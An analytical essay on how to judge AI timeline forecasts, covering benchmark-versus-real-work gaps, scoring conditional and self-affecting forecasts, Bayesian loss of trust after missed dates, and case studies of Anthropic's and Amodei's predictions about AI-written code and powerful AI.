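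The history of AI forecasting gives little reason to trust it. In a 2015 analysis of 95 AI timeline predictions, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala found that experts' forecasts looked no different from anyone else's. Sarma and colleagues point out that past predictions were mostly informal, with vague targets and no systematic tracking. Armstrong and Sotala's analysis is good evidence against trusting someone's AI forecast just because they work in AI. It can't show whether people with a strong scored record do better, because few of the people who made those predictions had one.

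### Benchmarks and work inside AI companies

Even an accurate benchmark forecast could mislead if AI does much worse at real work. In November 2026 the writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that it does, using OpenAI's and Google's figures on how often AI succeeds at their internal tasks. Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for tasks that were unclear or impossible.

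Estimates of METR's time horizon based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores, are 33 times as long as the figure for OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one for Google. AI 2027's original forecast is more than 100 times too high. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than either trend predicted, so the gap is widening.

That last finding matters most for timelines. A hundredfold gap is about 6.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, Kokotajlo's estimate in April, real work would lag the forecast by a little over two years. If the gap keeps growing, the delay will be longer and can't be calculated from the benchmark trend alone.

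Part of the gap was expected. METR measures how long a task takes a generally skilled programmer, and Naam accepts that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. Even after allowing for the full tenfold difference, the estimates based on benchmarks are three or four times too long, and AI 2027's more than ten times too long. METR (2026) had also warned that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight than for software tasks. In earlier results, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half of METR's original tasks, which were more like real work, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

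However, requiring 80% success makes AI look less capable than a lower threshold would. In "Research acceleration: The jagged frontier" (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% seven months earlier, in March. An AI that meets the 80% threshold only on tasks that take a person up to 16 minutes can therefore finish almost half of much longer ones. Staff also choose which tasks to hand over. If they give AI harder work as it improves, its success rate will rise more slowly than its ability.

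Five months is also a short period from which to infer a slowdown. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes a Wharton business school team that predicted in early 2026 that METR's trend would flatten. The next model released was well above the team's curve.

Naam's criticism applies less to the AI Futures Project's forecasts since August 2026, which depend more on coding uplift than on time horizon. Using uplift avoids the problem of extrapolating from benchmark tasks to real ones, but uplift estimates come partly from staff, who probably overrate their own productivity.

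Revenue measures real-world use without relying on staff estimates or benchmarks. The commentator Richard Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, cites Naam's chart against people who extrapolate benchmarks, and prefers to look at markets. But AI has most clearly exceeded forecasts, including AI 2027's, on revenue. Second Thoughts says both sides have a point, since revenue is extraordinarily high for such a young technology but still low for AI as capable as the benchmarks suggest.

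## How should a forecast be judged if it is conditional or changes what people do?

A conditional forecast should be judged only if its condition held, and the forecaster should word the condition so that others can check it. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues wrote that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". The assumption is sensible because a model of technical progress can't predict whether governments or companies will choose to hold AI back. But it also gives the forecasters a possible excuse if 2027 ends without such an AI. Anthropic has since announced a six-week delay to its next model, which is far too short to excuse a large miss by the AI Futures Project's own estimate.

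### Scoring a forecast with a condition

The usual method is to void the forecast if the condition fails, much as a bookmaker returns stakes when a match is cancelled. Suppose a forecaster thinks the condition has a probability *c* of holding, and that the milestone has a probability *q* of arriving in time if it does. If the forecaster announces *p*, the expected Brier penalty is

*c*[(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)].

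The factor *c* changes the size of the penalty but not the best answer, which is still *p* = *q*. Forecasters therefore still do best by reporting the probability they believe, as long as the announcement affects neither the condition nor the milestone.

A reader also needs to know how likely the condition is. Suppose a forecaster gives a slowdown a 20% chance, and gives the milestone a 55% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one. The overall chance is 0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 10% = 46%. The forecaster could therefore accurately say either "probably in 2027, barring a slowdown" or "probably not in 2027."

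Voiding can also bias the evaluation, because the cases left to score may be unusual. The AI Futures Project now forecasts how soon the milestone would come if nobody intervened, but the scorer sees only the cases in which nobody did. Suppose that without intervention the milestone would arrive in 2027 in 50 of 100 cases. Governments alarmed by such fast progress stop it in time in 20 of those cases, but they intervene in only 5 of the other 50, where progress is slower. That leaves 75 cases without intervention, and the milestone arrives in 2027 in 30 of them, or 40%. A modeller who correctly forecast 50% would look overconfident when scored on those 75 cases.

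Another option is to score the forecast when a slowdown starts, using the evidence built up by then. If a slowdown began in mid-2027, the invented forecaster from earlier would have put the chance of arrival by then at 24%, and would receive a logarithmic penalty of 0.27 instead of no score. This wastes less evidence, but it doesn't remove the bias, since a slowdown is still more likely when the milestone looks close.

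### Escape clauses, and how to write a better condition

A vague condition makes it easy to excuse a miss, because people look for reasons to void a forecast only after it misses. If an AI takes over a company's research in October 2027 despite months of new regulation, few people will ask whether the regulation was a "substantial" slowdown, but the forecaster's supporters will ask at once if this hasn't happened by January 2028. If they void half of all misses and none of the hits, then by the formula for unequal weights, someone who believes the probability is 50% would get the best expected score by announcing 67%.

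A very strict condition causes the opposite problem. Zvi Mowshowitz would be surprised to see nothing close to a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2028 "if we do nothing to slow down". Read literally, that condition would fail if a single company paused for a week. He obviously means something less strict, but a scorer would have to guess what.

A checkable version might read:

> This forecast is void if laws, agreements or company decisions intended to slow AI development delay the milestone by at least three months and push it past the end of 2027. In January 2028, a panel named today will estimate the delay. If there is not enough evidence to decide, the forecast counts.

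The last sentence matters most, because under it missing evidence counts against the forecaster. The panel's estimate is the weak point, because it requires a judgement about what would have happened otherwise. A condition based on a visible event, such as a law that stops the three largest American developers from training new models for 90 days, would be easier to check but would miss an informal slowdown.

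The panel could also move the deadline instead of voiding the forecast. If it found that deliberate measures had caused a two-month delay, the forecaster would have until the end of February 2028. This seems the better rule for AI timelines, because there are so few forecasts to score that discarding even one is a significant loss. It also gives the forecaster only as much extra time as the measures took away.

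### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI companies should slow down but not stop. Lotz (2026) reported the same day, in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, that Amodei also disclosed a delay at Anthropic in the essay. Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model acts as intended.

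*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the deliberate pause "very substantial". The pause gives supporters of the November forecast only a poor argument that the forecast's condition failed within three weeks of publication. Amodei was comparing six weeks with one American company's lead over another, which is rarely more than a few months, whereas the forecast depends on how much later the milestone arrives.

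Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic continues other research in the meantime. Lifland also modelled two versions of a waiting period before a company may use a new model to develop more capable ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

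| Measure | Median delay to the Superhuman AI Researcher | Median delay to TED-AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait from January 2027 | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |

These figures are uncertain, and they come from the forecasters' own model, which had badly underestimated AI's effect on research only weeks earlier. But the conclusion about the pretraining delay doesn't depend on the model being accurate. Three days is less than 1% of a year. Even if the model were wrong by a factor of 14 and Anthropic lost the full six weeks of progress, that would explain less than an eighth of a one-year miss.

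Small delays matter more when a milestone narrowly misses its deadline. Moving the invented forecaster's whole curve three days later leaves the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 at about 32%, while moving it two months later lowers the chance to 29%. A 60–90-day wait could therefore explain the missed deadline if the milestone arrived in February 2028, but not if it arrived in 2029.

The delay was also public before the forecast. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, points out that Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on 26 October, disclosed a delay of "more than a month". Lifland and colleagues published on 10 November, so they could have allowed for it. A forecaster can't fairly cite a slowdown as an excuse if it was public before the forecast.

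Outsiders would struggle to confirm even this much. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, although the author believes something moved because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had simply reached a natural gap between training runs. Any panel will find it hard to judge a condition that depends on a company's private calendar. Lifland's estimate is useful because it was recorded before anyone knew how 2027 would turn out, so the group can't easily claim later that the six weeks changed the outcome.

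### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast is self-defeating if publishing it makes the event less likely, and self-fulfilling if it makes the event more likely. Forecasts of AI timelines could be either. A warning that dangerous AI is close may persuade a government to delay it, or investors and rival governments to speed it up.

Sarma and colleagues call this feedback reflexivity in their RAND review. They suggest that forecasts of early AGI attract money, talent and official attention, which may speed up development, while forecasts of late AGI may reduce investment or make people complacent. Their main example is Moore's Law, which began as Gordon Moore's observation about progress in computer chips. The semiconductor industry then planned around the trend, and Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since any firm that didn't follow the trend would fall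 behind. They don't consider reflexivity a fault in itself, since a shared timeline can help people coordinate safety research as well as factories. But forecasters and AI companies share social circles and incentives, so they may also share their mistakes.

It is harder to say what an accurate forecast is when publishing it changes what people do. Suppose a milestone has a 50% chance of arriving by some deadline if nobody publishes a forecast, but for every 10 percentage points in a published forecast, alarmed governments lower that chance by 4 points. Publishing a forecast of 50% would then reduce the chance to 30%. Only a forecast of about 36% would still be accurate after publication. The economists Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) showed in *The Predictability of Social Events* that a correct public forecast usually exists even when people react to it, provided their reaction changes smoothly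 with the forecast.

Proper scoring no longer guarantees honesty in such a case. With the numbers above, the forecaster gets the lowest expected Brier penalty by publishing 39%, which makes the true chance 34%. Exaggeration helps because it frightens people into making the event less likely, so its absence is easier to predict. The gain is tiny in this example (a penalty of 0.228 instead of 0.230), but a forecaster with more influence could gain more.

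A better approach is to publish two probabilities of an outcome, one if nobody acts and one if people take a stated action. Sarma and colleagues recommend such conditional questions, partly because officials make little use of a bare 20% when they can't tell whether their choices would change it. Lifland's estimates for waiting periods are a good example, since a legislator can see roughly how much difference each would make.

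Giving two probabilities also makes it harder to claim that a wrong forecast was a successful warning. Someone who says "my forecast was wrong because people listened" needs to show who listened, what they did, and how much delay that caused. Anthropic's delay fails the last of these tests, and there isn't much evidence for the first. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gave the recent speed of AI progress as a reason to slow down. The November passage cites security and alignment. AI 2027 may have influenced the people who made the decision, but neither explanation requires it.

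### Whether AI 2027 sped up the race

Gary Marcus thinks the AI 2027 scenario pushed events in the wrong direction. He calls material like it "practically marketing materials" for OpenAI and Anthropic, which he says want people to think AGI is imminent so that they can raise enormous sums. He argues that outsiders' vivid stories about imminent AGI distract from the flaws in the companies' own claims and give more power to those racing hardest.

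The mechanism is plausible, and Sarma and colleagues describe the same one, but it is much harder to show that AI 2027 had a large effect. Before the scenario came out, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, as stated in its introduction, so investors had already heard the message from people with a much larger commercial stake. Revenue has also grown faster than the scenario assumed, which gives investors a separate reason to invest. Marcus does not estimate how much money or haste the scenario added, and anyone would find it difficult to do so.

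The charge also doesn't count against the forecast's accuracy unless the authors chose their date for its effect. Even a true forecast of early AGI would be excellent marketing for AI companies.

Kokotajlo and colleagues deny any such aim, saying the scenario is "not a recommendation or exhortation". They did hope to start a conversation about how to steer towards better futures. That is in slight tension with their goal of predictive accuracy, because successful steering would make the prediction wrong. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Kokotajlo told Semafor's *View* that the goal of that plan, too, was careful analysis and not persuasion. The authors therefore hope that the condition in their November forecast fails. This makes it unlikely that they meant to advertise for AI companies, but their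 intentions don't show what effect the story had.

A forecaster can't assume that a frightening date will make people more careful, because people can react very differently to the same warning. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed the call in Amodei's September essay to slow down, while President Trump rejected it with the words "whoever wins AI wins". Some readers dismissed the essay as marketing ahead of Anthropic's share sale.

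### What forecasters gain by shading their forecasts

Forecasters may also shade their forecasts to suit their careers. *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) compares two situations in which a forecaster might do this and finds that they create opposite pressures.

In the first, the forecaster wants to look well informed. Suppose everyone expects AGI in 2034, but a forecaster has private evidence that points to 2028. She gives the two equal weight, so her honest forecast is 2031. Readers who know how she weighs evidence can infer from 2031 that her evidence pointed to 2028. But she thinks 2031 is the best guess, so she would prefer them to believe that her evidence pointed to 2031. She can achieve this by publishing 2032 or 2033, which is closer to the consensus than her honest forecast. Readers eventually learn to expect this and stop taking her exact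 figure at face value. Ottaviani and Sørensen find that forecasts then become imprecise instead of biased. A forecaster who says only that AGI is coming "fairly soon" might be responding to this pressure.

In the second situation, forecasters compete for a single prize, and they exaggerate their differences because someone whose forecast is close to many others has to beat more rivals to win. The effect is extreme when there is only one yes-or-no question. Suppose three people give AGI a 5%, 32% and 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. The 32% forecaster can't win, even if 32% is exactly right, because the 60% forecaster has the best score if AGI arrives and the 5% forecaster has the best score if it doesn't.

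Publicity can work like such a prize. Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, studied twenty years of forecasts of American economic growth. The consensus was more accurate than almost every individual forecaster, yet many forecasters regularly strayed far from it. How far they strayed varied by industry, as one would expect if some employers valued publicity more than others.

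No comparable study exists for AI timelines. A bold forecast alone doesn't reveal the forecaster's motives, because an honest person with unusual evidence would also make one. Revisions are better evidence of motive. In 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland publicly moved their dates later, a change that made their forecast less dramatic and that Marcus reported in a headline. Someone who cared only about attention would have had good reason not to announce it.

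The incentive to exaggerate is easier to remove from contests than from reputations. One way is to pay people according to their own proper scores instead of their rank. If there must be a single winner, Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2018) propose a weighted lottery in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*. Each of *n* contestants starts with a 1/*n* chance of winning, which rises or falls by 1/*n* times the difference between their score and the average of the others' scores. Contestants can't improve their chances by exaggerating, because the chance of winning rises linearly with a proper score. If the score is one minus the Brier penalty, the 32% forecaster above would have about a 36% chance of winning whether or not AGI arrived.

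A contest with many questions can run one lottery per question and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. This encourages honest forecasts only if contestants regard the questions as independent, which is doubtful for AI, where one surprise can settle several questions at once. The method also needs many questions. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) shows that the number required to pick out a nearly best forecaster grows slightly faster than the number of contestants. These mathematical results assume that contestants understand the rules and want to win, so they don't show how much a lottery would change what real forecasters announce.

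Nobody can assign newspaper coverage or donations by lottery. Sarma and colleagues suggest that forecasting organisations should at least be independent of the companies whose futures they predict. That would remove one source of pressure, but an independent group still needs funders and readers, who may prefer a forecast that makes the group's work sound urgent.

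## How much should a missed date lower trust in a forecaster?

How much trust a forecaster should lose over a missed date depends on the probability they gave and on what other forecasters said. If AGI doesn't arrive by some date, a forecaster who gave it a 40% chance should lose a little of readers' trust, and one who gave it 90% should lose most of that trust. Forecasters also have to move their medians later after a miss, even if they have learned nothing else, so a later median alone is not a sign of bad forecasting.

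### What a single miss costs

Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by a deadline and another gives it 10%. A reader who can't tell which is the better guide starts at even odds. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, the reader multiplies those odds by the ratio of the probabilities the two forecasters gave to what actually happened.

If the deadline passes without AGI, that ratio is 0.6/0.9. The odds that the bolder forecaster is the better guide become 2 to 3, or a 40% chance (the match with the 40% forecast is a coincidence). If AGI arrives in time, the ratio is 0.4/0.1 and the chance rises to 80%. The table shows the same calculation for other forecasts, always against a rival who said 10%.

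| Forecast | Trust after a miss | Trust after a hit |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 47% | 67% |
| 40% | 40% | 80% |
| 60% | 31% | 86% |
| 90% | 10% | 90% |

If a forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by a certain date, and a reader thinks 40% and 10% are equally likely to be the right probability, the reader's own estimate is 25%. Trust in the forecaster should then fall ten percentage points if AGI doesn't arrive by that date and rise thirty if it does. This is fair because the reader thinks AGI is three times as likely to miss the date as to meet it, so the expected change in trust is zero.

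A forecaster with a good record starts with more trust. If the reader begins at odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the forecaster who said 40%, a miss lowers the chance that this forecaster is right from 80% to only 73%.

A missed date would hurt the AI Futures Project's credibility more now than when it published AI 2027. In November 2026 its forecasters gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, barring a deliberate slowdown. If a reader began with equal trust in them and a rival who said 10%, a miss would lower the reader's trust in them from 50% to 42% if their figure was 35%, or to 28% if it was 65%.

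People probably adjust their trust too much after weak evidence and too little after strong evidence. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found this pattern of overreaction and underreaction in a controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. A miss at 40% is weak evidence, so readers may punish it too harshly, and they may forgive a miss at 90% too easily.

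### Repeated misses and lucky hits

Misses on unrelated questions add up. Suppose one forecaster gives each of five events a 40% chance, a rival gives each 10%, and none of them happens. If both were equally trusted at the start, the first forecaster now has a 12% chance of being the better guide, nearly as low as after a single miss at 90%. One hit at 40% would multiply the first forecaster's odds of being the better guide by four, enough to offset between three and four misses.

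Misses should lower trust less when the predictions are related. Suppose a forecaster makes ten predictions at 40%, all of which depend on whether one training method keeps working, so that either all ten come true or none does. If none does, the reader's trust in the forecaster should still be 40%, the same as after a single miss. Someone who treated the ten misses as independent would lower it to below 2%. Likewise, ten linked successes should raise trust only as much as one.

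Todd's forecasts for the LEAP panel give only a mild reason to lower trust. Besides the miss on FrontierMath, Todd expected AI to score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test, by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% a year before then. Todd traces the low forecasts to the same two errors and corrected both by the end of 2025. The two misses should therefore lower trust little more than one would.

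When a forecaster misses repeated deadlines for the same event, the reader can multiply the probabilities of each miss, because each new forecast already takes the earlier misses into account. If a forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving in 2027 and then, after a miss, a 40% chance of arriving in 2028, the probability of both misses under those forecasts is 60% × 60%, or 36%.

A correct date can also mislead, because with enough forecasters somebody will be right by luck. Suppose 1% of forecasters are skilled and have a 50% chance of naming the right year, while the rest pick one of 20 years at random. Someone who names the right year then has only about a 9% chance of being skilled. A second success, on an unrelated question with the same odds, raises that to about 50%.

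### Why the date has to move

The invented forecaster from earlier had a median of early 2029 and gave the milestone a 32% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. Suppose 2027 ends without it, and the forecaster learns nothing else. The new median is the date that splits the remaining 68% of the probability in half, which is where the original curve reaches 32% + 34% = 66%, in late 2030. The median has moved about 19 months later, although the forecaster's view of AI hasn't changed.

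The same thing happens every year that the milestone fails to arrive:

| Nothing by the end of | New median | Years from then | Chance of arrival in the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | late 2029 | 2.9 | 20% |
| 2027 | late 2030 | 2.8 | 22% |
| 2028 | late 2031 | 2.8 | 22% |
| 2029 | late 2032 | 2.9 | 22% |
| 2030 | early 2034 | 3.0 | 21% |

Here, one unchanged distribution keeps the milestone about three years away for four years, a pattern that critics of AI forecasts often mock. The most likely year also moves to 2028 once 2027 has passed, and to 2029 once 2028 has passed, so anyone who reports only the mode will announce "most likely this year" every January.

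Trust in the early forecaster, relative to the late one whose median was mid-2035, still falls from 50% to 42% if transformative AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, and to 30% if it hasn't arrived by the end of 2030. Refusing to postpone the forecast would be worse, because a forecaster who kept a median of early 2029 after 2027 passed without transformative AI would be claiming that progress had looked better than expected.

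### How to recognise bad revisions

Forecasters should expect their probability for a fixed event to stay the same on average. If they expect to lower it next month, they already have a reason to lower it today. The invented forecaster gives the milestone a 67% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. There is a 32% chance that it will arrive by the end of 2027, which would raise the figure to 100%, and a 68% chance that it won't, which would lower the figure to 52%. The average of these two results, weighted by their chances, is still 67%.

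Medians don't follow this rule, because they usually move later until the milestone arrives. A run of small postponements is therefore not evidence of poor forecasting. A fairer check is to take the old distribution, rule out the dates that have passed, and compare its median with the new one. From April to December 2025, ruling out those dates moves the hypothetical forecaster's median only about four weeks later. A forecaster whose median moved about two years in that time, as Kokotajlo's did, must have had other reasons, and the changes due to those reasons should not keep going in the same direction.

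Lifland's AGI median moved earlier five times in a row. The AI Futures Project records it as 2060 in 2021, then 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and finally 2031 in April 2025. If moves in either direction were equally likely, the chance of all five going the same way would be one in sixteen, and time passing without AGI tends to push a median later. Lifland had at first discounted short timelines because he thought the field attracted people who believed in them. He seems to have accepted the evidence too slowly, though five moves are a small sample. The pattern did not continue, as his next two moves were to later dates. His return to earlier dates in November 2026 may also have been overdue, as Mowshowitz argued.

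Forecasters can also change their minds too much. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) measures movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability, and uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*). For someone who updates correctly, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Take the probability that two coin tosses both come up heads, which starts at 25%. If the first toss is heads and the second is tails, it rises to 50% and then falls to 0%. The movement is 0.25² + 0.5² = 0.31, more than the initial uncertainty of 0.19. But if the first toss is tails, the movement is only 0.06, and the average over all four outcomes is 0.19, the same as the initial uncertainty.

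A forecaster whose probability swings between 30% and 60% with every new model, and who ends up no more certain, is probably overreacting. Augenblick and Rabin compared how much forecasts moved with how much uncertainty fell, using more than 3,000 people's forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events. The forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. People who revised too much on one event tended to do so on others.

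The test is weak for any single question. If a forecast starts at 50%, someone who updates correctly has less than a 5% chance of total movement above 2.69. A 30-point swing adds 0.09, so reaching that cutoff would take about 30 swings. Simulations suggest that the true cutoff is closer to 1.31, which would still take about 15.

Testing whether a forecaster updates correctly also requires probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin show that when someone reports only an expected value, such as an average date, any series of reports could come from correct updating, because nobody knows how surprising the evidence was. Published medians have the same problem. A forecaster who wants to be testable should give a probability for the same fixed deadline, such as AGI by the end of 2030, at every update.

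### Excuses, and when to accept them

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected the excuses that political experts gave for failed forecasts in the book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He had asked experts beforehand how likely each outcome was if their own view was right and if a rival view was, which are the figures that Bayes' rule needs. Those who turned out wrong generally changed their minds by less than their own figures required. Tetlock found seven kinds of defence, and forecasters of AI could use all of them:

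| Defence | A version about AI | When a reader should accept it |
|---|---|---|
| The conditions weren't met | "I assumed no slowdown" | The forecaster stated the condition in advance and it clearly failed |
| An outside shock intervened | "Nobody foresaw the war that stopped chip production" | The shock explains the whole delay, and the forecast did not claim to cover such events |
| It almost happened | "We were one breakthrough short" | A measure chosen in advance came close to the threshold |
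| Just off on timing | "It is still coming" | The event has since happened, at a date the forecaster had thought reasonably likely |
| The subject is too unpredictable | "Nobody can forecast AI" | The forecaster's distribution was wide from the start |
| It was the right mistake | "Better too early than too late" | The probability was honest, and the forecaster argued from the stakes |
| Something unlikely happened | "I did leave a 10% chance of this" | The 10% is on record, and the forecaster accepts the loss of trust |

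The timing defence is common and needs the most care, because a timeline is a claim about timing. Before the event happens, "it is still coming" is a new forecast that needs its own date and probability. Afterwards, the reader can compare the error with the spread the forecaster gave. If the invented milestone arrives at the end of 2030, it will be nearly two years after the median but well within the forecaster's 80% range. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said that AI had progressed about as expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". An error of that size is modest for a trend over many years, but it would be a complete miss for a forecast that something will happen within six months.

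It is tempting for AI forecasters to say that a missed prediction almost came true, because they can always describe a benchmark score as nearly high enough. A forecaster who wants credit for a near miss should also accept less credit for a narrow hit. A forecaster who blames a miss on unpredictability also gives readers a reason to ignore the next forecast.

### Amodei's 90%

On 10 March 2025, Dario Amodei made a forecast that the press has repeated ever since. He thought that AI would be writing "90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and said that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it writes essentially all of it (transcript in Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). The deadline for the first claim was therefore 10 September 2025. The second claim could hardly turn out false, because he said only "may", a word people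 often leave out.

Amodei did not say whose code he meant. The Information assumed he meant all code everywhere, and six months later asked Anthropic's chatbot to grade the prediction. The chatbot gave it an F, estimating that AI wrote 20–25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's estimate is poor evidence, but the true figure would have to be several times higher for the prediction to be correct on that reading.

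The forecast missed even on the narrow reading, which covers only code at Anthropic and is more favorable to the forecaster. In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, published by Redwood Research in October 2025, Ryan Greenblatt used public statements and conversations with staff to estimate that AI wrote about 50% of the code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase, though some teams had reached 90%. Counting every script that somebody ran once might have brought the total close to 90%.

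Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts Claude's share of the company's merged code in the low single digits before February 2025 and above 80% in May 2026. By September 2026 Claude was writing more than 90% of contributions to the codebase, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, a report on the company's share prospectus. If the May figure was below 90%, these figures suggest that Amodei's claim came true at Anthropic 14 to 18 months after he made it, rather than in the three to six he predicted. Greenblatt had guessed 9 to 15 months, so he was probably a little early as well.

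The two company figures may not measure the same thing. As Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out, the prospectus does not define a "contribution", which could be a line or a whole set of changes. According to the prospectus, engineers also each contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. If Claude wrote exactly 90% of that by volume, each engineer would still be writing about 4.5 times as much by hand as in 2024, which is implausible for people who now mostly direct and review. Either Claude's share by volume is well above 90% or the prospectus counts something else.

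The evidence on the twelve-month claim comes mostly from individuals. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, reported that Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding agent, had written no code by hand for more than two months, but one enthusiastic engineer is a poor guide to a whole company. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) is by a sceptic who saved the prediction for a year, expecting to laugh at it, and then decided that AI might well be writing 90% of all new code. The post adds that much of this was software nobody would otherwise have written. If people write as much code as before and AI adds nine times as much, AI's share is 90% even though no programmer has been replaced.

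Greenblatt also estimated how much the miss should lower Amodei's credibility. He read the claim as roughly a 65% chance of success within six months, and thought his own more cautious forecast would have beaten Amodei's by a little over one bit. One bit is a factor of two in the odds, so a reader who had thought the two equally likely to be the better guide would still give Amodei about a one-in-three chance.

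Amodei's later comments about the prediction worried Greenblatt more than the miss itself. In an interview about seven months after making the prediction, Amodei called it "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then said that it held on many teams but not uniformly. When a forecaster calls a miss a success, readers have reason to doubt their reports as well as their forecasts. Greenblatt concluded that readers should rely on Anthropic's precise published figures and give much less weight to Amodei's offhand remarks.

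### Powerful AI by early 2027

Anthropic's larger prediction has not reached its deadline. It concerns "powerful AI", which matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, works on its own for days or weeks, and can use any digital tool a person can. Anthropic and Amodei have worded the prediction in several ways:

| Statement | Wording | When it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, October 2024 | "could come as early as 2026" | Never, since it gives no probability |
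| Submission to the White House, 6 March 2025 | "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | Never, for the same reason |
| The same submission | "will be built during this Administration" | January 2029 |
| Web page summarising the submission | "we expect" it "in late 2026 or early 2027" | Mid-2027 |
| Amodei's interview, 10 March 2025 | Two, three or maybe four years, with 70–80% confidence | March 2029 |

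Anthropic's web page has the strongest near-term wording, and it credits the prediction to the essay, which was much more cautious. Anthropic's submission (2025) is also more cautious than the web page, though its claim about the current administration is firm. A critic who quotes only the web page and a defender who quotes only the essay could both be accurate.

Greenblatt made Anthropic's prediction testable in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (November 2025). He took it to mean that AI could fully automate AI research, remote scientific work at most companies, and most office jobs that people can do remotely. If AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, the prediction has clearly failed. This test leaves out one item on Anthropic's list, the ability to control laboratory equipment and robots, so it is slightly generous to Anthropic.

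Greenblatt assumed Anthropic meant that its prediction had about a 50% chance of coming true, and he put the chance at 6%. If a reader starts out thinking that either is equally likely to be the better guide, a miss would lower Anthropic's chance of being the better guide to 35%, and a hit would raise it to 89%. Greenblatt agrees that one failed 50% forecast should not change anyone's mind very much. He thinks it is more important that Anthropic admit a miss promptly, because its safety plans depend on people believing what it says about its models.

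Multiplying this by the loss from the 90% claim would leave Anthropic at about 21%. That is too harsh because both claims depend on the same view of how fast AI is improving. Someone who held that view should have become less confident about early 2027 once the coding date passed, which would make a miss in early 2027 less surprising.

To get earlier evidence, Greenblatt compressed the AI 2027 story into a schedule that reaches powerful AI in March 2027. On this schedule, AI usually completes engineering tasks that would take a person many months by September 2026, and fully automates research engineering by December. In October, OpenAI's agents were completing about 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks. Anthropic's agents may be better, but the gap between the schedule and OpenAI's results is wide enough to make Anthropic's date look doubtful.

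The same year of evidence can justify one forecaster moving their dates earlier and another moving theirs later. If METR's central estimate of AI's effect on research at Anthropic is right, progress has still been faster than Greenblatt expected. He had planned for a result between his own forecast and the schedule. In that case he would move his dates earlier, while Anthropic should probably move its dates later.

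### Forecasters who were too slow

A forecaster also misses a date when an event arrives early, but this is easier to overlook because no deadline passes. The same arithmetic applies. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving a famous open mathematical problem by the end of 2027, and AI solved one in 2026. If a reader had trusted Todd and a rival equally, and the rival had said 50%, trust in Todd would fall from 50% to 12%. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the mathematics olympiad in 2025, which it did, so trust in them would fall further on that question against a similar rival.

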